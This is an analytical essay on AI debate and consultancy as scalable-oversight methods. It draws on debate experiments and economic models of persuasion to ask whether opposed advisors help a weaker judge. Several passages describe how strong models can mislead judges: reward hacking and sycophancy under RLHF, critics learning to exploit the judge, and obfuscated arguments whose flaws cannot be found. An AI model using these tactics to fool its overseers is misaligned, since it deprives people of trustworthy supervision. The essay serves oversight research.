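# Whether separating advisor and judge roles in AI debate reduces persuasion

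## Who argues, who decides, and how persuasion is measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system whose answers its supervisors cannot easily check. Two strong models argue over a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the exchange and decides which model won. Debate is one of a family of methods called scalable oversight, which also includes simpler designs in which one strong model advises the judge without an opponent. In all of these designs, the strong side argues and leaves the decision to the weaker judge. Designers hope this separation makes it harder to persuade the judge of something false. That hope needs justification, because the judge may still learn nearly everything about the question from parties who are trying to win.

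### Grading a stronger model

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge gives the scores. Both methods require the grader to tell good outputs from bad ones, which gets harder as the graded model improves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the usual form of this problem, in which a trusted but weaker judge must evaluate the output of a powerful model that is not yet trusted, with that model's help if necessary.

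A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in a single consultation, where a wrong answer misleads someone about one question. In training, the algorithm receives only the judge's verdict, expressed as a number, so the truth of an answer matters only to the extent that it influences the judge. If the judge prefers a wrong but better-presented answer to a correct one, the algorithm makes answers like the wrong one more likely. Over many such comparisons, the model's outputs drift towards whatever the judge overrates.

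Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF produces models that sound truthful but may not be. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list forms this takes, including sycophancy (telling users what they already think), bragging and misleading the user. They add that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model being trained, which is the case that matters for overseeing more capable systems. Judge hacking means winning verdicts through a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

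A judge does more harm by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. A useful measure of persuasion therefore has to measure the effects of true and false advice separately.

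### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human reads the exchange and names the winner. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge first feels able to decide. After Bob's opening, the judge might have felt sure of Bali without having thought of the passport.

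The full case for Bali over Alaska is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to read. A debate follows only one branch. If both sides give their best reply at each step, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two professional go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by putting a fast, mechanical checking procedure H in the human's place. If H answers a question q unaided, the questions within reach form the complexity class P, those that a computer can settle quickly. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence x and H checks it, the condition for a "yes" becomes

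∃x H(q, x)

and the reach grows to NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have a quickly checkable proof. Add an opponent who may reply with any y, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so that Alice wins only with a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question (polynomially), debate under perfect play reaches PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can decide with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The lone advisor is the "there exists", and the opponent is the "for all". On this account the gain beyond NP comes from the opponent. But H is a procedure that never misapplies its own rule, and the agents have unlimited computing power. The result concerns what debate could reach with a sound judge, and it is silent on how often an unsound one gets fooled. Irving and colleagues themselves call it an analogy.

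They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, then saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing three pixels each before the judge chose between the two digits. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of images. When the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won less often, on 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither debater could fake a pixel, so apart from giving a false label, the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which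 pixels to reveal.

The proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true in a given setting is treated as an empirical question. If it is true, the hope is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training can find play close to such an equilibrium.

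### One advisor or two, and who picks the answer

A yes-or-no question taken from the vacation example makes the later protocols easy to compare. A traveller without a passport has leave in three weeks. Can she go to Bali? The correct answer is yes, because an expedited passport takes two weeks, but the judge has never heard of the expedited service.

In consultancy, a single advisor, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability and let the judge ask questions between speeches. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument as a round of debate. A consultant assigned the answer "no" can accurately quote the ordinary waiting time for a passport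 and say nothing more. The judge can ask whether there is a faster way, but has to think of the question, and the same consultant answers it.

In assigned debate, two advisors each argue for one of the two answers. When one cites the ordinary waiting time, the other can mention the expedited service. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had both debaters write at the same time in each of three rounds. They allowed 150 words for each debater's argument and 300 for a consultant's. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried sequential turns, in which the second speaker reads the first speaker's new argument before answering.

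In the original 2018 design, both agents choose what to argue and may choose the same answer. Experimenters introduced the practice of assigning answers. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) objected that a consultant forced to defend a random side is too weak a baseline, and proposed letting the consultant choose. The model picks a side and justifies it, and a non-expert estimates the probability that this side is correct, which becomes the training reward. On a new question, the side the model picks is taken as the answer. Roger notes that this is much like ordinary RLHF, where a model can say anything and is rewarded for being convincing. A commenter who had worked on the earlier experiments replied that the fifty-fifty split was there for comparison. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers is also right 90% of the time, without having supervised anything.

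The name "open consultancy" has since acquired a weaker sense. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did not train any models. They took their assigned consultancies and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues point out this difference, which matters because a model that has never trained against a judge has had no chance to learn what misleads that judge. Kenton and colleagues built open debate the same way. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the model's own answer, and the other automatically gets the opposite.

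In proposer-critic debate, a proposer works out a solution instead of defending an answer fixed beforehand, a critic responds, and the judge rules only on whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, so both advisors can win or both can lose. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution, yet one of their two critic prompts asks for an honest broker who confirms correct work. That instruction conflicts with the reward, because a critic who confirms a correct solution and is believed by the judge gets almost no reward. On the Bali question, the critic can respond to a proposer's "no" by bringing up the expedited service, but if the proposer answers "yes", the critic still has an incentive under the 2026 reward rule to find fault.

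### Five separations

"Separating the advisor from the judge" can refer to five different arrangements, and a protocol may have some of them without the others.

Separation of decision means that whoever argues does not give the verdict. Consultancy already has it completely. So does RLHF, where one model writes and annotators or a reward model score its output. The failures that worry people about RLHF therefore arise even with this separation in place. The separation is absent when a model marks its own work. It is also absent in OpenTrust, a hypothetical protocol in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), where the advisor picks an answer and the judge always believes it, so the advisor effectively decides. Consultancy and debate both have the separation, so an experiment comparing them can measure the effect of adding an opponent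 but not the value of the separation.

Separating the two roles' interests through their rewards supplies that opponent. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues (2026), the judge votes eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Opposed interests don't require a second model, since both roles use the same weights with different prompts. Irving and colleagues had also recommended using one model for both roles, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

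Separating information means that the judge cannot see everything the advisors see. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories averaging some 27,700 characters. The debaters read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, at most 250 characters a turn. This deliberate gap in knowledge is meant to imitate a future gap in ability. It may be a poor imitation, so Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, logic and science to their 2024 study, where the judge and debaters have the same material. Withholding information can also protect a judge. Michael and colleagues held back each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write. Recchia and colleagues suggest that an ideal judge would not know which side the untrusted model favours.

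In a fourth arrangement, the judge does not learn alongside the advisors. The digit judge of 2018 stayed fixed during play, and its designers warned that training judge and debaters together would assume knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to work without. Another reason, from Roger, is that a judge who learns from an honest open consultant could end up trusting it every time, and then every answer would earn the maximum reward and training could no longer correct anything. However, a frozen judge cannot learn from having been fooled, so it will keep falling for the same error.

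Finally, the judge and advisors can be separate models, with different weights or from different families. This is rarer than one might expect. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo in both roles in some of their matches. The 2026 training runs used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class advisor and a Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge, and all five pairings in the study by Elasky and colleagues stay within one developer's models. Family may matter. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its general ability suggested, and the researchers speculate that judges favour prose from their own family. Models from the same family might also share blind spots, which formally separating their roles would not remove.

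### Reasons and manipulation

Being open to persuasion is not a fault in itself, since a debater who mentions the expedited passport service both persuades and informs the judge. A protocol should discourage influence that works whether or not the answer is true. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in politics* that distinguishing it from other forms of power is both important and difficult.

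On one natural account, manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Flattery and a very confident tone fit this account reasonably well, but the consultant who argues "no" on the Bali question fits it badly. Everything that consultant says about the ordinary waiting time is true, and the judge reasons correctly from it to a false conclusion because the consultant leaves out the expedited service. An opponent is well placed to correct omissions, and here could do so with one sentence about that service. An opponent can do less about tone or length, because the available response is more words, which also have a tone and a length.

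Experiments seldom show which kind of influence was at work. Khan and colleagues define a debater's persuasiveness as its win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of sides. This measure needs no answer key, so it can be used when nobody knows the answers. But it doesn't distinguish winning with evidence from winning with bluster, and a better measure is possible when there is an answer key.

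### Persuadability and discrimination

A judge follows true advice at rate f_T and false advice at rate f_F. Persuadability is the average of the two rates, (f_T + f_F)/2, and discrimination is their difference, f_T − f_F.

Suppose the question has two possible answers and half of the advice is true. On the true half, the judge is right whenever the judge follows the advisor, which happens at rate f_T. On the false half, the judge is right whenever the judge refuses, at rate 1 − f_F. So

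accuracy = ½ f_T + ½ (1 − f_F) = (1 + f_T − f_F)/2.

Only discrimination appears in the result. Persuadability has dropped out, and two judges can differ greatly in how far they yield to advice while being right equally often. More generally, if a share p of the advice is true,

accuracy = p f_T + (1 − p)(1 − f_F).

Judge A below follows advice readily, and judge B is much harder to move.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
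|---|---|---|
| Follows true advice, f_T | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Follows false advice, f_F | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Persuadability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy if half of the advice is true | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if nine-tenths is true | 84% | 60% |
| Accuracy if one-tenth is true | 36% | 60% |

A protocol that turned judge A into judge B would greatly reduce persuasion, but it would not improve accuracy if half of the advice were true. It would lower accuracy by 24 points with mostly honest advisors and raise it by 24 points with mostly dishonest ones. For the same reason, a judge who merely defers to an honest model can score well on accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when free to choose which answer to argue for, chose the correct one on over 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would appear to provide excellent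 oversight there without providing any.

Persuadability is always 0.5 in an assigned debate over two answers, because the judge must side with exactly one debater. Each time the judge follows the false side, the judge fails to follow the true side, so f_T + f_F = 1. A judge who flips a coin and a judge who is never wrong both score 0.5. Consultancy has no such constraint, since the judge may believe one consultant who argues "yes" and another who argues "no" on the same question. If persuadability is 0.8 under consultancy, it must therefore fall to 0.5 under debate, whether or not the judge learns anything from the opponent. Only a rise in discrimination would be evidence that the judge did.

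Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a single advisor's two scores, f_T when it argues for the truth and f_F when it argues against it, must add up to one only if the debaters are identical and speak simultaneously. In open and proposer-critic debates, the true and false proposals come from different questions, so the two scores can vary independently and persuadability becomes informative again.

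The same researchers propose a measure close to discrimination, the agent score difference. It is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an advisor argue for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an advisor argue for that. A judge who believes a truthful advisor with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6 scores log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In practice they prefer a version with squared errors, which avoids infinities and expands to twice the difference between the two probabilities. Except for the factor of two, this version is discrimination calculated from the judge's stated beliefs instead of verdicts.

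Other studies use different measures, which can give conflicting results. Kenton and colleagues (2026) report the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. When half of the advice is true, it is 0.25 for judge A and 0.20 for judge B. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. It is about 0.56 for judge A and 0.60 for judge B. The two measures therefore rank the judges in opposite orders, although both judges are right 60% of the time. Both teams had sensible reasons for avoiding plain accuracy, which rewards a judge for defaulting to the more common verdict, but a gain on one of their measures may not be a gain on the other.

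A judge's average discrimination can also hide questions on which the wrong answer is more convincing, which matters once an advisor trains on the verdicts. Roger notes that an open consultant who knows what will convince the judge picks the correct side of a question exactly when the best case for that side is more convincing than the best case for the other. A judge with an average discrimination of 0.2 might have 0.4 on two-thirds of the questions and −0.2 on the remaining third. On that third, the advisor is rewarded more for arguing the wrong side, and training will tend to teach it to do so.

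### The case for separation, as premises

The argument that debate protects a judge needs roughly five things to be true.

1. Opponents have reason to expose what the other side hides.
2. The truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.
3. Judges respond to refutation more than to style.
4. All of this survives training, when both sides optimise for the verdict.
5. Advisors can find the needed refutations at a feasible cost.

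The 2018 claim about lying and refuting combines the second, third and fifth of these, but they can fail separately.

The opponent's motive depends on how the debaters are rewarded. If one receives r and the other 1 − r, a debater who knows about the expedited service and keeps quiet lowers its own reward. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but thought this would be worse, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the debaters could collude on consistent lies. However, rewarding debaters for winning gives a critic as much reason to attack a sound answer as an unsound one, and in the 2026 training runs critics with no word limit came to exploit the judge. Opposed rewards also don't guarantee that debaters will argue against each other as well as they can. Roger points out that training reinforces only the successful moves a model has already tried,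 so a model that avoids trying its best arguments against its opponent may never learn to use them.

Intuitively, truth is easier to defend because a lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and each claim added to protect it can also be attacked. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a hidden photograph of a cat. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. Many questions are harder to settle this way. If the answer depends on weighing a dozen weak considerations, there may be no single detail that exposes the lie. Truth's advantage may also come more from the judge hearing both sides than from the answer itself. A commenter on Roger's post argued that one could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another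 that it is irrational, and that a non-expert might accept either when hearing it alone. If so, a lone consultant gains little from being right.

The judge still has to notice the refutation and give it enough weight. Under the rules of the 2018 game, a debater should lose for one exposed flaw, even if their other points still look good, because otherwise a debate cannot stay short. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that human judges might find this unintuitive and need explicit instruction. They also worried about belief bias, the habit of grading an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's correct reply may not persuade the judge. Khan and colleagues found cruder biases in their model judges, which were swayed by the order of the debaters and the length of their arguments. To compensate, the researchers had to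 swap the order and cap the word count. If style influences the judge more than refutation does, a second advisor adds another source of stylistic persuasion.

Any advantage truth has with untrained advisors might not last once they are trained. Kenton and colleagues (2024) prompted their models to debate without training them for it, and they caution that, in theory, debate ensures accurate supervision only when the debaters' training has converged. Irving and colleagues describe one way training might fail to converge. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

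The most technical of the five premises concerns computing power. The complexity result gives the debaters an unlimited amount, so they can find any flaw that exists, but real advisors have limited resources. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, summarise earlier work showing that a debater on the wrong side can build a long, complicated argument to which the honest side has no short, simple rebuttal. Such an obfuscated argument is false, yet neither debater can feasibly locate its flaw. Suppose the consultant's "no" on the Bali question rested on a forty-step calculation through visa rules, flight schedules and processing times, and one step was wrong. The opponent would know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the calculation fails. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety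 case sketch based on debate*, accordingly present debate as one possible answer to the oversight problem, which works only under stated assumptions and needs more research.

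## One advocate or two before a rational judge

Economists have studied for some forty years whether rival advisors reveal what a single advisor would hide. The advisors in these studies are litigants, lobbyists and sellers, and much of the work assumes a judge who reasons flawlessly. A lone advisor can influence such a judge only by controlling the evidence, not through flattery or confusion, and this is the kind of influence an opponent should be best at removing.

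### A prosecutor with no opponent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena. He cannot lie about the results, because the judge sees which investigation he chose and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

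If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation settles every case beyond doubt, she convicts 30% of the time. He can do better by choosing an investigation that settles less. Suppose it has two possible outcomes, g (pointing to guilt) and i (pointing to innocence). A guilty defendant produces g with probability a and an innocent one with probability b. By Bayes's rule, the judge convicts on seeing g if

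0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b) ≥ ½, which simplifies to 0.3a ≥ 0.7b.

The prosecutor wants g to come up as often as possible, so he maximises 0.3a + 0.7b within that limit. Raising a adds convictions and also loosens the limit, so he sets a = 1. He can then raise b as far as 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. The probability of g is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

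She makes no mistake in her reasoning. When she sees g, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts (a value of b slightly below 3/7 would make conviction the better choice). Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs about guilt average to the 30% she started with. She needs to think guilt is at least 50% likely to convict, so she can convict in at most 60% of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an advisor gains at least as much in this model as in any other form of communication with the same rational judge, so no lone advocate could get her to convict more often than that.

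Of 100 defendants, the judge rightly convicts all 30 who are guilty, wrongly convicts 30 of the innocent and rightly acquits the other 40. She is right 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. Her discrimination has risen from 0 to 4/7, because she now follows the advice to convict in every case where it is true and in three-sevenths of the cases where it is false. But the advice is true in only 30% of cases, so the 30 extra correct convictions are offset by the 30 wrongful ones. The evidence was valuable, but the prosecutor got all the benefit. Separating the judge from the prosecutor kept her from being worse off, since a rational judge can always ignore what she hears, but the prosecutor still won twice as many convictions as he would have by telling the plain truth.

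A stricter standard of proof would help the judge even without an opponent. Suppose she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor's best choice of b falls from 3/7 to 1/21, convictions fall to a third of cases, and she is right 96.7% of the time. Robertson models a judge who gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, and finds that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion when her aversion is extreme, provided that he does not underestimate it. If he designed his tests for a judge with a threshold of 50%, a judge with a threshold of 90% would acquit everybody. So a strict standard leads to better evidence only if the advisor knows about it. An advisor trained on a judge's verdicts might learn the standard from experience. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor in roughly this position, who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants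 but not how many are guilty.

### Adding a defence

The prosecutor's success depends on his complete control over what the judge learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an unexpected witness could disrupt that control, because the prosecutor would have to report the testimony even if it hurt his case. A defence lawyer who can order further tests threatens it more systematically.

Suppose the defence moves second. After each g, it orders a test that proves guilt in 2% of guilty defendants and otherwise shows nothing. When the test shows nothing, the probability of guilt falls from 50% to 49.5%, so the judge acquits.

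| Of 100 defendants | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Prosecutor alone | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| Prosecutor, then weak defence test | 0.6 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100% |

When an opponent is added, convictions fall from 60% to 0.6%, but the judge's accuracy barely changes. Someone who looked only at the conviction rate would wrongly conclude that the opponent had solved the problem.

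The large gain in accuracy comes when the prosecutor anticipates the defence's reply. If his evidence leaves the judge with a belief μ in guilt between one-half and certainty, the defence can order a test that either proves guilt or pushes her belief just below one-half. The chance of conviction is then about 2μ − 1. At a belief of 75%, she would convict only half the time, whereas if the prosecutor had revealed the truth himself, she would have convicted 75% of the time. He therefore does best by revealing everything, and the judge convicts only the guilty 30%.

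Gentzkow and Kamenica's "Competition in Persuasion" (2017) generalises the problem to any number of advisors who choose their investigations at the same time. Nobody has private information at the start, and the judge sees all the results. If both lawyers in the courtroom example can order any test, only full disclosure is stable, because as long as the judge is uncertain, the side she would rule against gains from another test.

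When advisors can run only certain tests, competition between them may increase or reduce what the judge learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the exact condition under which rivals never provide less information than they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants. Each advisor must be able, whatever the others do, to bring about alone any feasible outcome that is more informative. They call such an environment "Blackwell-connected", after the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out how to rank experiments by how much they reveal. The condition also guarantees that adding an advisor, or setting the advisors' interests further apart, does not reduce what the judge learns. Their companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), allows every advisor any test, including tests whose results correlate with the other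 advisors' results, and finds that greater competition then tends to increase information.

The condition can fail in a simple case. Suppose a defendant is guilty exactly when two blood samples match. Each sample is equally likely to be of either of two types, and 30% of pairs match. The prosecutor may test only one sample and the defence only the other. Testing one sample doesn't change the probability of a match, so the defence leaves its sample untested and the judge acquits everyone. A lone prosecutor who could test both samples would have told the judge more.

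Rivals may also control only the information about themselves. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models advisors who each disclose evidence about the quality of their own proposal, hoping the judge will choose it. Each advisor discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but discloses everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. Two debaters who each praised their own answer and never examined the other's would be in a similar position. Much of debate's advantage over such a contest must therefore come from allowing debaters to attack each other's answers.

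Human subjects also disclose less than the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a laboratory experiment with the same title as the 2017 article, a second advisor increased the total information revealed and raised the judge's earnings, but disclosure remained incomplete.

### Facts the advisor already has

Unlike the prosecutor, who decides what to find out, an AI advisor often knows the relevant facts already and decides which to mention. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies this problem with parties who can prove what they know or withhold it, but cannot forge evidence.

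Even one such party may reveal everything. For example, sellers might each hold a certificate grading their product from 1 to 10. If buyers assumed that a hidden certificate was average, sellers with a 10 would show theirs. Hidden certificates would then be worse on average, so sellers with a 9 would show theirs too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers eventually treat silence as an admission of the lowest grade, so an opponent would have nothing left to reveal.

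This works only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists, that the seller has it, and which grades the seller would like her to believe in. The judge in the Bali example has never heard of the expedited passport service, so cannot hold its omission against the consultant.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally sufficient for this less knowledgeable judge either. Two tobacco companies compete for smokers, for example, but neither gains from publicising evidence that all cigarettes cause cancer. Competition is sufficient if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Whenever the judge is heading for a decision other than the one she would make with full information, at least one party must prefer the fully informed decision and be able to prove the facts that lead to it. No mistaken decision is then stable, because that party has a reason to speak up, and the judge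 does not need to know what to ask.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the premise that debaters expose what their opponents hide. When debaters are assigned opposing sides of a two-answer question, one of them always wants the correct verdict, so the requirement about preferences is met automatically. But that debater must also have proof, and the judge must recognise it as proof. When models choose their own answers, both can end up defending wrong ones, and then neither wants the correct verdict.

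### Who bothers to look

Evidence also has to be found, and in *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how to pay for the search when the decision-maker cannot directly observe effort or its results and can only base payment on the final decision. She chooses cause A, cause B or the status quo. Searching for evidence to support either cause costs an agent K and succeeds with probability x. If evidence turns up for only one cause, the decision-maker adopts that cause. If it turns up for both or neither, she keeps the status quo.

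Suppose she hires one agent per cause and pays each a bonus w when their cause wins. An advocate who searches wins with probability x(1 − x), the chance of finding something while the rival finds nothing. An advocate who does not search never wins. A bonus of w = K/(x(1 − x)) is just enough to make searching worthwhile. Each advocate's expected payment is then K, which just covers the cost of searching.

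Suppose a single agent has to search on both sides and earns a bonus whenever either cause wins. Searching on one side earns the bonus with probability x. Searching on both earns it with probability 2x(1 − x), because two successes cancel out and leave the status quo. The second search adds only x(1 − 2x) to the chance of a bonus. With x = 0.4 and K = 1, two advocates cost 2 in expected bonuses, while a single agent costs 6. If x is one-half or more, a single agent won't make the second search for any bonus.

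So two advocates are better here even though nobody hides anything. An agent who has found a good argument for one side has little reason to look for one that would undo it. This result depends on basing rewards only on the decision, as debate training does. If useful information could be rewarded directly, a single agent would have less reason to stop searching early. However, *Partisan Advocates* allows such contracts and still finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

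### Two advocates or a neutral investigator

The judge could instead investigate for herself. Lawyers call this the inquisitorial procedure, as opposed to the adversarial one, where the parties bring the evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can decide who bears the burden of proof.

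In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994), Shin had already shown that unravelling weakens when the arbitrator cannot verify how much the parties know, because a silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing. A simplified numerical example shows how the burden of proof helps. The plaintiff and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right. The plaintiff finds proof of the truth with probability 0.8 and the defendant with probability 0.4, and each presents it only if it helps their own case. If both stay silent, either the plaintiff is in the right and found nothing (probability ½ × 0.2 = 0.1), or the defendant is in the right and found nothing (probability ½ × 0.6 = 0.3). The arbitrator should therefore rule against the silent plaintiff, who would probably have found proof if it existed. This ruling will be wrong in 10% of all cases. An arbitrator who searched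 alone and found proof with the average probability of 0.6 would have to guess in the other 40% of cases and would get half of them wrong, or 20% of all cases.

If both parties found proof with probability 0.6, silence from both would favour neither, and the adversarial error in this simplified case would also be 20%. The adversarial advantage comes from the gap between the parties, which fits the explanation in Shin's 1996 working paper that improving one party's information brings increasing returns. Two debaters running on the same weights have little or no such gap. Debate has a different advantage over a weak judge working alone, who might find proof only 10% of the time and would then be wrong in 45% of cases.

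Other models are less favourable to advocates. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, lets the participants decide how hard to search and finds that either system can be more accurate, although advocates put in more effort. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat the question as statistical. Each party presents its most favourable piece of evidence and the court works from these two extremes, whereas an inquisitor averages a sample. Neither method is always better. Extremes are informative when evidence falls evenly between fixed limits, but very misleading when there are a few outliers, because each side will present the outliers that favour it. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial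 procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the inquisitorial one may still be better because private wealth limits what a party can spend on its case.

Kim (2017), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, finds that a judge decides more accurately with her own expert than with the litigants' experts, given the same amount of advice. This would be a serious argument against debate if a neutral expert were available, but in AI oversight the only experts capable enough to advise the judge are often the models whose honesty is in question.

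### What the models assume about judge and evidence

In Bayesian persuasion, the judge understands how the information is generated and reacts to it rationally (Kamenica 2019). If she doesn't, the 60% ceiling disappears. If she took every g as proof of guilt, the prosecutor would choose a test that always came out g, and she would convict everyone and be right 30% of the time. On an open-ended question, it may not even be possible to specify what correct updating would mean. A contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion of persuasive AI, expects that listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. Milgrom and Roberts assume less about the judge when interests are opposed, but she still has to draw the right conclusion once she has the facts.

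Those facts must also be verifiable. A judge can verify the revealed pixels in the 2018 digit experiment or passages quoted from a story, but cannot verify that a step in a proof is valid without being able to follow the proof. If all claims are equally easy to make and the judge can check none of them, a debater with the wrong answer can say whatever a debater with the right answer would say, and a rational judge should ignore both. Many real cases lie in between, because a party can fake evidence but only with some effort or expense. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, likewise lets the cost of producing evidence depend on how the party actually behaved. An opponent can therefore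 help even when lying is possible, but only if a false case is harder to make than a true one. The two may be about equally hard for a language model to write.

Unequal knowledge can defeat competition even when neither side is totally ignorant. In the blood-sample case, each side knew something, but neither could reveal the answer alone. Debaters with the same weights and documents appear to have equal access to the evidence, but one who wrote a long solution may similarly know which step is weak, while the opponent has to search for it.

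The courtroom example also assumed that the defence's tests were free. Suppose instead that each test costs c, as a fraction of what an acquittal is worth to the defence. When the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability μ, a test lowers the chance of conviction from 1 to about 2μ − 1, a gain of 2(1 − μ). The defence will not test if c is larger than this gain, so the prosecutor can leave the judge at a belief of 1 − c/2 without prompting a test. With c = 0.2, a third of defendants are convicted and the judge is right 96.7% of the time. With c = 0.5, convictions rise to 40% and accuracy falls to 90%. With c = 1, the defence never tests, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants and is right 70% of the time, the same as with no opponent. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw the opponent cannot feasibly find, has the same effect as a very large c.

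## Experiments comparing one advisor with two opposed debaters

Real judges do not reliably follow Bayes's rule, so only experiments can show how much an opponent helps them. Most of the studies below keep the judge separate throughout and vary only whether the advisor has an opponent. Judging by the economic models, the gain should be largest when the advisors hold evidence that the judge cannot see but can verify, and smaller when the judge already has that evidence.

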